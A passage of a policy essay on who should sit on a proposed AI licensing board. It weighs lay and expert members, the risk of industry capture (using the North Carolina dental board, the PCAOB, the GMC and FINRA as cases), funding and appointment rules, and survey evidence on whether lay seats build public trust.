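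The Cambridge board spent much of its time learning the basics, which members of a permanent board could do before their first case. Cambridge now trains residents who want to serve on laboratories' safety committees. The course that City of Cambridge (2017) announced covered molecular biology, gene editing and how to assess biological risk, and the residents watched a mock committee meeting. Lipson (2023), in *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, also tells laboratories to train committee members in the material they will review. Lipson chairs the city's biosafety committee and believes that community members bring accountability, but he offers no measure of whether training helps them find problems. An AI authority could easily test this by giving new members an old evaluation with a serious flaw, before and after training, and counting how many notice it.

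The board could also do less of its work under time pressure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's testing processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result soon goes out of date. They also want early evaluations labelled as warranting only provisional confidence. With this approach, lay members could spend months on the general requirements. A model with an unfamiliar ability would still put them under time pressure, but the board could license a small release and wait for more evidence before allowing a larger one.

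### Secret evidence

Some test results will be too dangerous to show to members without security clearance. Hassabis modelled his plan on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, but Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI evaluator would soon produce such information and become a target for spies.

The simplest solution is to give every member a security clearance on appointment. But whoever grants clearances gets a veto over who can serve effectively, so a government could keep out a critic without giving a public reason. The law could require a written explanation for any refusal and allow an appeal to a judge.

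In Cambridge, scientists who disagreed with Harvard could hear its claims and answer them. If only the developer's staff and a few officials have seen a test result, lay members have no opposing expert to listen to, even if they are cleared to see the result themselves. The board would need to clear some independent critics as well. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a partial precedent. Its judges have no special technical training, and they rule on secret requests for surveillance. Since 2015 the law has provided for outside advisers who are eligible for clearance, some with expertise in communications technology. The court shows that generalists can work with classified evidence, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how well they judge it.

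Nguyen and colleagues also warn that national security designations expand when nobody defines them in advance, and they want the rules on secrecy settled before the first finding is classified. A lay member could help write those rules, since deciding what the public may know isn't purely technical.

### Advisers of their own

Staff decide which of METR's three figures goes in the summary and whether the confidence intervals go in an appendix, so they can mislead a lay member without writing anything false. A board could require them to report every plausible scoring rule and describe any disagreement among the evaluators, but someone would still have to check that the staff had done so.

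Lay members could have their own technical staff to read the full file and look for what the summary left out. The Cambridge board's right to hire consultants and demand documents was an early version of this. For laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms, Lipson similarly recommends that local authorities hire safety consultants to review applications and carry out inspections, and pay them out of permit fees. An AI authority could charge developers in the same way, as long as the developers had no say in whom it hired.

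There is little evidence that such advisers help. The Cambridge board did well by most accounts, but it also had opposing scientists and plenty of time, so nobody can say how much its powers contributed. Lay members might simply defer to their own advisers instead of the board's staff. This would be less likely if they had two advisers who held different views of AI risk and had to explain their disagreements in front of the members.

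Independent oversight also has to be maintained. By the spring of 1979, the Cambridge committee responsible for enforcing the city's recombinant DNA rules had lost too many members to function. Scheffler found that the city had also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, a mistake that came to light when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory there.

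## Whether membership rules prevent capture by the industry

Most people who can find the weak point in a model evaluation learned how by working on frontier models, and the laboratories do most of that work. A board of experts may therefore see a licence application much as the applicant does, even if nobody on it has taken a bribe or expects a job in return. Legislatures have tried to prevent this in other fields by limiting how many seats insiders can hold, with mixed results.

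### Where the experts work

Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories. Stanford University's AI Index gave a similar figure of 71% for North American graduates in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Researchers who stay in universities often need a company's computers to do their work. Even METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, receives computing credits from laboratories it works with.

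People also move between the laboratories and the government bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, later joined Anthropic. These two examples don't show how common such moves are, and neither suggests wrongdoing. The institutes would probably be worse at testing models if they hired nobody from the laboratories.

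*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes three forms of capture. The "materialist" form works through money and jobs. "Information capture" happens when a company shows regulators only what it chooses to, or more than they can read. "Cultural capture" happens when regulators identify with people in the industry, defer to the famous ones, or feel loyal to those they know. A board member who did her doctorate alongside a laboratory's head of safety may, without noticing, find his explanation of a failed test more convincing than a stranger's.

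One example from AI policy is the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". But companies had their own seats in the group, so the case provides little evidence about independent experts who used to work for them.

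### Licensing boards run by practitioners

State law requires most American occupational licensing boards to have a majority of members who hold the licence the board issues. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), by the Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Allensworth, counted 1,790 boards, of which 1,515 (85%) had this requirement. Its purpose is to have people who know the work judge whether others do it properly, but these members also decide who may compete with them.

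North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists elected by other dentists, a dental hygienist, and a consumer appointed by the governor. In the 2000s, non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, often in shopping malls and salons. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, and the non-dentists left the market.

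In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. State bodies are normally immune from antitrust law, but the Court held that a board loses this protection if active practitioners control it and the state doesn't actively supervise it. The majority reasoned that a profession's ethical standards can blend with its commercial motives in ways that even practitioners find hard to detect, so it didn't need to find that the dentists had acted in bad faith.

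The ruling let states keep practitioner majorities on their boards if they supervised the boards more closely. Oklahoma's governor, for instance, ordered boards to send certain decisions to the attorney general for review. A state could therefore address the conflict of interest without appointing more lay members, though that depends on how carefully the attorney general reviews the decisions.

The case also shows that capture can make rules too strict. The dentists gained from a wide definition of dentistry, and a large AI developer could likewise gain from licence conditions that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A board with an insider majority might look tough on safety while mainly protecting the companies already in the market.

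### Two accountants out of five

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Auditors had previously relied heavily on reviewing one another. The PCAOB has five full-time members, and exactly two of them must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of the two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. The audit firms' clients pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee, and members can't take a share of any audit firm's profits.

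The other three members are independent but not lay in any strong sense, because the Act requires every member to understand financial disclosure and accountants' obligations to investors. That requirement excludes lay people such as a hospital nurse. This arrangement is the closest existing model for an AI board that wants outsiders who can follow the technical argument.

A serious failure under this rule happened among the staff, and no rule about who held the PCAOB's five seats could have prevented it. In 2015 a PCAOB inspections official took a job at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and brought confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former colleagues passed on more. KPMG's staff used this information to review the audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in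 its training exams. By then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the PCAOB's members, had replaced all five.

The PCAOB's enforcement also looked weak. In *How an Agency You've Never Heard of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk* (2019), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 audits by the four largest firms that PCAOB inspectors had found seriously defective. The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their employees. A defective audit isn't always misconduct, and inspectors may get a firm to improve without punishing it. But the board rarely penalised the largest firms, despite its outsider majority.

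### Equal numbers at the General Medical Council

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and can bring cases to have them suspended or struck off. Doctors used to hold most of its seats and elected many of its members. Its membership became a public issue after Harold Shipman, a family doctor, was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry concluded that he had killed about 250. The GMC had let him keep practising with a warning in 1976, after he was convicted of drug offences.

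Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman Inquiry, criticised the GMC in her 2004 report for putting fairness to doctors ahead of the protection of patients. She wanted elected doctors to lose their majority on the council, because they might see themselves as representing the profession. The government ended the elections. Since 2009 the council has had equal numbers of lay and medical members, all appointed, at first 12 of each and since 2013 six of each.

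The effect of the new membership is hard to measure because other reforms came soon afterwards. Doctors now have to show periodically that they are fit to practise, and since 2012 a separate tribunal service has heard the cases against them.

One later case suggests that the GMC was at least no longer reluctant to act. A tribunal suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. The GMC went to court to have her struck off instead, and won in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision that August. Many doctors were furious that the GMC had, in their view, blamed one person for the failures of an understaffed hospital. If they were right, a regulator can prove its independence by being severe and still make bad decisions. The case can't show that the lay members caused the severity, because nobody knows what a council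 of elected doctors would have done.

### FINRA and "composition drift"

FINRA, Hassabis's template for an AI regulator, requires public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Its board has 12 public and ten industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor must have no material business relationship with an industry member. This rule covers financial ties but not background, so a long-retired brokerage executive could presumably qualify.

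Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thinks FINRA's fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than spend what it takes to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", which warns investors away, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities lawsuits, searched public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has a commercial interest in such disputes, but FINRA's total of zero is right only if SLCG was wrong about all 13.

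In 2026 FINRA was relaxing its oversight further. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that some firms were moving from examinations every four years to every six, and that FINRA was settling more systemic problems informally. It hired two outsiders, both with industry ties, to review its enforcement. An investor advocate told a congressional hearing in March that the changes were a path to "appeasement" of the industry, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). FINRA's chief executive says it cares more about the right outcome than the number of cases or the size of fines. Visiting low-risk firms less often could be sensible, but only later losses to investors would show whether FINRA picked the right firms.

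Nguyen and colleagues report a concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest shift over time and the board moves away from public priorities. They don't say who raised it or give figures, but the idea is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows that a small drift would be enough to move the board.

Suppose the insiders on a board always vote together, and each outsider has an independent probability *q* of siding with them. The same binomial sum as in Condorcet's theorem then gives the insiders' chance of winning.

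The table compares the four bodies with a seven-member board under the HFEA's rule, which gives insiders two seats.

| Board | Insiders | Outsiders | Outside votes needed | Insiders win if *q* is 10% | Insiders win if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina dental board | 6 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GMC since 2013 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 47% | 88% |
| FINRA | 10 | 12 | 2 | 34% | 91% |
| PCAOB | 2 | 3 | 1 | 27% | 66% |
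| Seven members under the HFEA's rule | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8% | 47% |

FINRA's public majority is fragile because the ten industry governors, if they vote together, need only two of the 12 public governors to win. If each public governor's independent chance of siding with them rose from 10% to 30%, the industry would win about nine in ten contested votes instead of about a third, with no change in the board's composition.

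In practice, insiders don't always vote together. Small brokerages have different interests from large ones, and an accountant who left practice years ago may be stricter with auditors than a politician would be. The figures therefore show how exposed each board is to capture, but can't predict its decisions. They suggest that a bare majority of outsiders gives little protection, especially on a large board.

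FINRA's second defence against capture is that the SEC must approve its rules. Congress strengthened that supervision in 1975 after finding that self-regulation had left gaps. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC gained more power to change the private bodies' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. Witnesses at the March 2026 hearing generally wanted FINRA to stay independent under tougher SEC oversight. Congress and the witnesses mainly looked to SEC supervision, rather than the number of public governors, to address their concerns about self-regulation.

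### The AI regulator under review at the White House

On 17 July 2026 Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. President Trump had not yet seen it. The body would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Their article didn't describe a board, and it was unclear who would pay for the body or what tests it would run.

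Giving banks a role would make the board less dependent on AI developers. Banks buy AI systems and fear AI-assisted hacking, so they have reason to want strict tests of a model's ability to break into computers. They have much less reason to care whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, so a board on which the two industries check each other would still leave out risks that fall on neither.

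The plan had not advanced in public by 3 September, when the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described it as reportedly under consideration. Later that month, Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* reported that the laboratories were working on a regulator of their own. Even a body set up by the industry itself would need a law, partly because competitors who agree on common rules risk an antitrust case like the one against the North Carolina dentists. Some Republicans were already accusing the laboratories of trying to write rules to protect themselves from rivals, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned of an AI cartel.

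The administration then took a voluntary approach. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows the difficulties because he chaired the SEC when it replaced the PCAOB's members. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* says the force was considering mandatory incident reporting. The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

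CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the force met the companies on 3 December and announced some dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for a meeting of an independent committee of its own board by 31 January 2027. Neither step creates a regulator. The committee members would be independent of the company's managers, but as directors they would still owe duties to the company. The auditor would work for the company it audits, and Congress decided in 2002 that this arrangement needed a public inspector.

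Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, criticised the FINRA model in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written in September for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank. He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation, "but never the entire thing", and warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. On this view, the make-up of the board is secondary, because even a well-chosen board would have only the powers and duties that the industry and Congress had agreed to give it. An AI law could meet much of his objection by keeping the final decision on a licence with a public authority.

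Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Hassabis did, disagrees and thinks the board's composition "may be the most consequential design choice". The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a public authority would follow whichever party held the White House. A president couldn't dismiss the members of a private, nonprofit board. Steele worries more about the companies' influence and Thomas more about the president's, and a body designed to resist one may be more open to the other.

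### Independence without lay members

A legislature could give every seat to experts and try to prevent capture by regulating members' money, careers and appointments. The obvious first step is to ban members from holding shares in AI companies or working for them. This removes the most direct incentive to favour a developer, and it works equally well for a machine-learning researcher and a judge. The shortage of independent experts is less of an obstacle than the PhD figures suggest, since a board of seven needs only a handful. It is a much bigger problem when hiring the staff, who do the testing.

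Rules about past employment are harder to get right, because a person who left a laboratory years ago and sold their shares may know better than anyone which precautions it skips. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main model-testing office, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A government that can reject people case by case for their old jobs can also apply that objection to some laboratories and not others. A fixed waiting period after leaving, the same for every laboratory, would prevent that.

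Cooling-off periods bar members from taking industry jobs for a set time after they leave, such as a year or two. Von Knebel describes evidence that commissioners who later went to work in the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. Other studies found that companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. These findings are compatible, because a regulator can build a reputation by being demanding and still soften when a job offer is close. A cooling-off period makes the offer less valuable at that point.

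A ban on working for a laboratory after leaving the body can be expensive for an expert. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the pay of a good AI engineer. An expert who could earn that much, but had to take a university job at $250,000 instead, would lose $1.5 million over a two-year ban and might refuse the appointment. The same ban would cost a judge or a nurse nothing, because no laboratory was likely to offer either of them that job. This is a practical advantage of lay members, unrelated to their judgement. The body could compensate departing experts during the ban, but paying each of them $750,000 a year would be hard to defend in public.

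Nguyen and colleagues would rather make evaluation a profession with stable careers, so that good testers don't need to join a laboratory. Thomas similarly proposes that each developer name safety officers from among its staff, who might need a licence from the regulator and would have their own committee reporting directly to the board. An officer who refused to sign off a test would then have colleagues and a credential outside the company. The committee could also help with information capture, because warnings would reach the board without passing through management.

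#### Who pays

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. They would keep industry money away from the people who define "safe". Thomas would instead put a compulsory levy on companies that provide computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, so no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. A statute would set the levy's minimum and maximum.

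Thomas's levy is less neutral than it sounds, because some of the largest providers, including Google, also build frontier models. Compulsory fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work, and every five years the agency negotiates the terms with the companies before Congress renews the fees. Von Knebel links these fees to faster approvals and to more drugs later being withdrawn for safety reasons, though other changes in drug regulation could account for some of this. A levy fixed in permanent law would give the industry fewer chances to bargain.

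Neutral funding also doesn't give evaluators access to models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that laboratories now decide for each release whether outsiders may test it, and that testers work under confidentiality agreements. Even a well-endowed evaluator would therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and so would a board that relied on its reports. Nguyen and colleagues want access and multiyear funding written into the same agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

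#### Who appoints

California's abandoned commission split its appointments between the governor and the legislature, which protects a board from control by a single politician. Thomas wants to protect a board from both the industry and the government. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. The supervising agency could veto approved candidates but not choose them, and only the board could remove a member.

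With FINRA's numbers, a candidate would need the votes of six of the ten industry governors, so five of them could keep anyone off the board. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and a mutual veto would surely produce them. It would also exclude people whom the industry merely dislikes, including many who would be good at the job. After a few rounds of appointments, the independent governors might all be people the developers were comfortable with, and the appointment rule would itself have caused the composition drift. A legislature could drop the industry's veto over independent seats and keep the rest of his scheme.

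#### What the other rules leave out

Conflict rules, levies and split appointments can remove most of the financial reasons to favour a developer. They do much less to prevent cultural capture, because a researcher with no shares and no job offer still has friends in her field and holds its assumptions. A lay member has an advantage here because he didn't train with the people whose work he is judging, though he may lose it after several years of friendly meetings with them. Even at the start, he is less confident than an expert about contradicting a famous scientist. Lay members can also have financial ties, as some of the FDA's patient and consumer representatives do through drug-company funding.

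Some outsiders could resist both pressures. An air-crash investigator or a specialist in hospital infections is used to technical argument and has no obligations to AI researchers. Thomas considers fluency in AI essential, but he wants governors with judgement and "adversarial-oversight skills" more than winners of the Turing Award, and he compares such governors to activist investors. Several of these people would count as lay members of an AI board. They would be better placed than a retired laboratory scientist to question the field's assumptions, and less likely than a randomly chosen citizen to accept a confident answer without challenge.

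## Whether membership affects public trust and credibility

The public seems to like experts at least as much as ordinary citizens as decision-makers, which weakens the case for lay seats as an easy way to earn public trust regardless of what the lay members contribute. Critics who doubt that lay members improve decisions often concede that they make decisions easier to accept. Researchers have tested a similar claim by telling people about a decision, varying who made it, and asking how legitimate it was, and the results generally don't support it.

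### Experts and citizens in survey experiments

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, expected participants to rate a jury of ordinary users as the most legitimate process. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts on subjects such as vaccination and electoral fraud, each with a decision to remove the post or leave it up. The decisions were random, but each participant read that some came from a panel of experts, some from a jury of Facebook users, some from a paid contractor and some from an algorithm. Participants rated the legitimacy of each process by answering five questions, such as whether it could be fair and whether it should have the authority to decide, for a total score from 5 to 25.

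Participants scored the expert panel 1.68 points higher than the jury. Whether they agreed with the decision mattered far more. Those who agreed most gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who agreed least, and one step up the five-step agreement scale raised the score by 1.87 points, more than the difference between the panel and the jury. Participants who disliked the decision marked down the experts about as heavily as they did the jury.

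Half of the participants who trusted the experts most cited their training and knowledge. Only 8% of those who considered the experts the most impartial cited their independence from Facebook. About 30% of all participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody had vetted the jurors properly. Because the descriptions were very short, one participant reasonably asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

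The other direct comparison used a question much closer to acceptable risk. In *A matter of life or death*, Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019) surveyed 1,243 people in December 2017, while the Finnish parliament was considering whether to legalise euthanasia. They asked respondents to imagine that a group had discussed the subject and recommended either allowing euthanasia or not. The group consisted of either experts, ordinary citizens or members of parliament. Some respondents also read a short argument for the recommendation. The table gives the average legitimacy rating on a scale from 0 to 1, with equal weight given to the results with and without an argument.

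| Who made the recommendation | Respondent disagreed with it | Respondent was neutral | Respondent agreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary citizens | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Experts | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Replacing politicians with experts raised the rating by about 0.05, and replacing them with citizens raised it by slightly less. When respondents got the recommendation they preferred, the rating rose by 0.10 or more. Christensen and colleagues also report partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.09 for the outcome and 0.01 for who made the recommendation. On a simpler question, whether this was an acceptable way to decide, the group's identity made no statistically significant difference.

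These experiments suggest that lay people have some advantage over politicians but none over experts. The result is surprising for euthanasia, since a doctor has no special authority on whether a patient should be allowed to die. The respondents may have assumed that "experts" included philosophers or people who work with the dying. They may also have trusted educated people to think harder about the question than lay people would.

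The Finnish results also suggest that written reasons may not win over people who dislike a decision. People who got the recommendation they wanted rated the process about 0.11 higher than people who didn't when no argument was given, and about 0.19 higher when one was. Most Finns had probably heard these stock arguments before, so a licensing board that answered a specific objection might do better. A duty to give reasons is still useful to a court, even if the reasons persuade nobody who disliked the decision.

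Both experiments used subjects on which people already had opinions. Pan and colleagues picked posts because people disagreed about them, and seven in ten Finnish respondents favoured euthanasia. Few people will have a view on whether an AI developer should release a particular model, so the outcome should matter less at first. The neutral column in the table is the better guide to such decisions, though it rests on only about 40 people for each combination of group and argument. If someone then used a licensed model in an attack, nearly everyone would have a view on the licence, and two lay seats would be unlikely to protect the board from public anger.

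Neither experiment included a mixed board. *The Legitimacy of Representation* (Peters and Arnesen, 2017) came closer with a survey experiment in Norway that varied the decision-makers' characteristics and how they were selected. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group that resembled them and whose members had been chosen for their expertise. Resemblance also made unfavourable decisions easier to accept, which expertise alone hadn't done in the Facebook experiment. An AI board might therefore gain much of the acceptance that people expect from lay seats by choosing experts of different ages, classes and regions. It might gain as much from lay members with obvious competence in another field, such as the hospital nurse, but these studies didn't test that combination.

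### Whom people say they trust to oversee AI

Pollsters studying AI ask about kinds of institution but hardly ever about kinds of member. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025. In it, 78% gave a score of at least six out of ten for how important it was that a responsible body monitor the most capable systems. The next question, about increasingly capable AI systems, was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

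"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but some of these respondents may have firmly believed that none of the options deserved their trust. Among respondents who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The question was about running AI systems rather than licensing them, and the options did not include a panel of scientists or a panel of citizens.

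Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on a 2026 American survey, bears more directly on membership. Respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure guardrails on AI, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. They gave community input into decisions about AI a much lower priority than accountability and child safety. The sample was 2,036 people, interviewed online, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom takes no money from AI companies, but it has an interest in the finding about independent experts because it sponsored California's SB 813, which relies on independent verifiers.

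A nationally representative British poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent AI regulator, according to *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals and generally preferred public authority to self-regulation by companies. But *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, cites polling in which people preferred that AI be regulated by the companies developing it. Answers to such questions evidently depend a good deal on the wording and the other options offered.

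Independent members can be experts, so a legislature can't infer from the 89% figure that it should set a quota of lay seats. *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, by Rozas and Pérez-Durán, reports an experiment that tests views on seats more directly. They showed 1,200 people in Spain profiles of an imaginary EU regulator that differed in who sat on its management board and ethics committee, and in whether its decisions were binding. Because the profiles varied the roles of member states and stakeholder groups, the experiment is a better test of representative seats than of lay ones.

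### Google's council and the Homeland Security board

Survey respondents react to a label such as "experts" rather than to the named members of a real body. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, promised "diverse perspectives" and said the council would meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. The members included a privacy researcher, a mathematician, a philosopher, a former diplomat, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

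The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal for views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that a second member, Dyan Gibbens, was also controversial because her company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry and thousands of Google employees had already protested against Google's military work. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met.

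James was a lay member, since her field was public policy. Her seat might have reassured conservatives who thought Google was biased against them, but it destroyed the council's credibility with Google's own staff. The case also shows a limit of the survey experiments, which measure the average reaction of people with little at stake. On average, those people care more about the outcome than the membership. The council had produced no outcomes when a few thousand people who cared intensely, and whose work Google needed, forced it to close over its membership.

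Google chose all eight members itself, so nobody else was committed to defending the choice. An AI authority with a disputed member would be in a stronger position if the legislature had confirmed her under published criteria. Her opponents might still distrust her, but they would find it harder to claim that the regulated industry had picked her.

The US Department of Homeland Security drew the opposite complaint in 2024, when it appointed the heads of AI companies to its new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Critics objected that these companies would be advising the government on the safety of their own products. On 20 January 2025, the acting secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, before anyone could tell whether the executives' presence had damaged the board's advice or reputation. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and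 Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the decision "brash and shortsighted".

DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board, along with several unrelated committees. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) dates the notice to 12 March. The department cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and did not criticize the board's membership. Developers and foreign governments have little reason to rely on an advisory board that a secretary can abolish by notice, whether or not company heads sit on it.

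### Lay members after mad cow disease

Britain added lay members to its scientific advisory committees after the public had lost trust in a system of expert advice. For years, ministers had relied on scientific advice to assure people that British beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease", in cattle. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans, and the human form was fatal.

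Jones and Irwin (2013), in *Un espace d'engagement citoyen?*, study the lay members who later joined these committees. They treat the change as an experiment in "scientific citizenship", in which members of the public take part in work previously reserved for officials and scientists. They also write of "so-called" lay members. Their doubt about the label is reasonable if these members were as unlike most of the public as the HFEA's.

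The introduction of lay members is poor evidence on trust because it came with other reforms. The government set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000 to separate food safety from the ministry that also promoted farming, and advisers began to publish more of their work. If people later had more confidence in British beef, lay members may have contributed, but so may the new agency, the greater openness, or the decline of the BSE epidemic in cattle.

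BSE also shows that the public holds mistaken reassurance against experts. People were angry that they had been wrongly reassured, though few could have named anyone on the committees that advised ministers in the early 1990s. A lay member who had asked the scientists how sure they were, and insisted on publishing the answer, might have protected the government's credibility far better than one who was merely mentioned in a press release.

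### Four audiences

A licensing board needs credibility with several groups at once, and they don't all want the same members.

| Audience | Members likely to reassure it | Basis for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Experts independent of AI companies, preferably people like themselves | Survey experiments and polls |
| Developers | People with practical knowledge of AI | Business groups' letters on SB 813 |
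| Courts | A majority with no commercial stake in the decision | The Supreme Court's ruling on North Carolina's dentists |
| Foreign regulators | Their own nominees, or people without ties to American firms | Nguyen and colleagues' argument, which nobody has tested |

The evidence on developers is the most likely to mislead, since a trade association's letter is a bargaining position. Surveys of specialists don't fill the gap. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) questioned 29 European AI experts on subjects including citizen participation, but only two came from industry. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, but only 17% of those contacted answered, and the survey took place in autumn 2019, before the laboratories had products that anyone proposed to license.

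What a developer says about a board's credibility may also depend on whether the board gave it a licence. If outcomes matter here as they did in the Facebook experiment, a refused developer will find fault with any membership, but the membership can affect how convincing its complaint is. A developer refused by seven people who had never tested a model could tell journalists that the board didn't understand the evidence, and many of them would believe it.

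Judges care more about whether the board was lawfully constituted, stayed within its powers and gave reasons than about whether its members reassure the public. Lay members rarely help or hurt with these, though a lawyer among them might help. Pan and colleagues point out that the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions on content, has many lawyers and judges among its members. When it ruled on Donald Trump's posts after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, it reasoned much as a court would and interpreted its own powers narrowly. If an AI board had the same habits, its decisions might survive most appeals, but it might be slow to act on a danger that its statute hadn't named.

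The hardest conflict is over foreign members, who may make a board more credible to regulators abroad but less credible to the public at home. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments so that other countries will accept an American certificate. In the RAND survey, Americans who cared more about monitoring AI were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership, which suggests that foreign members needn't put people off. But Axios reports that support for international cooperation in Fathom's survey fell from 47% to 34% when respondents were told that the United States would have to cede control. Giving a foreign member one vote in seven would cede very little control, but a politician who disliked the board could still describe it as foreigners deciding what American companies may sell.

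One way to avoid the conflict is to reassure different audiences through different parts of the system. Foreign regulators could send observers to the tests, developers could question the evaluators' methods before the board met, and the board's seats could go to people whom the public and the courts would accept. This works only if each group cares about the part it is offered. A foreign regulator may be satisfied with the test results because it can make its own decision about the risk, but a trade union that wanted a vote is unlikely to accept a chance to see the testing instead.

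### Lay seats without influence

People who see a nurse and a judge on an AI board may assume that these members influence its decisions. If they later learn that five experts outvote the lay members whenever the two groups disagree, they may trust the board less than if it had never had lay members. Both supporters and critics of lay seats have reason to worry about this, but there is little evidence on it.

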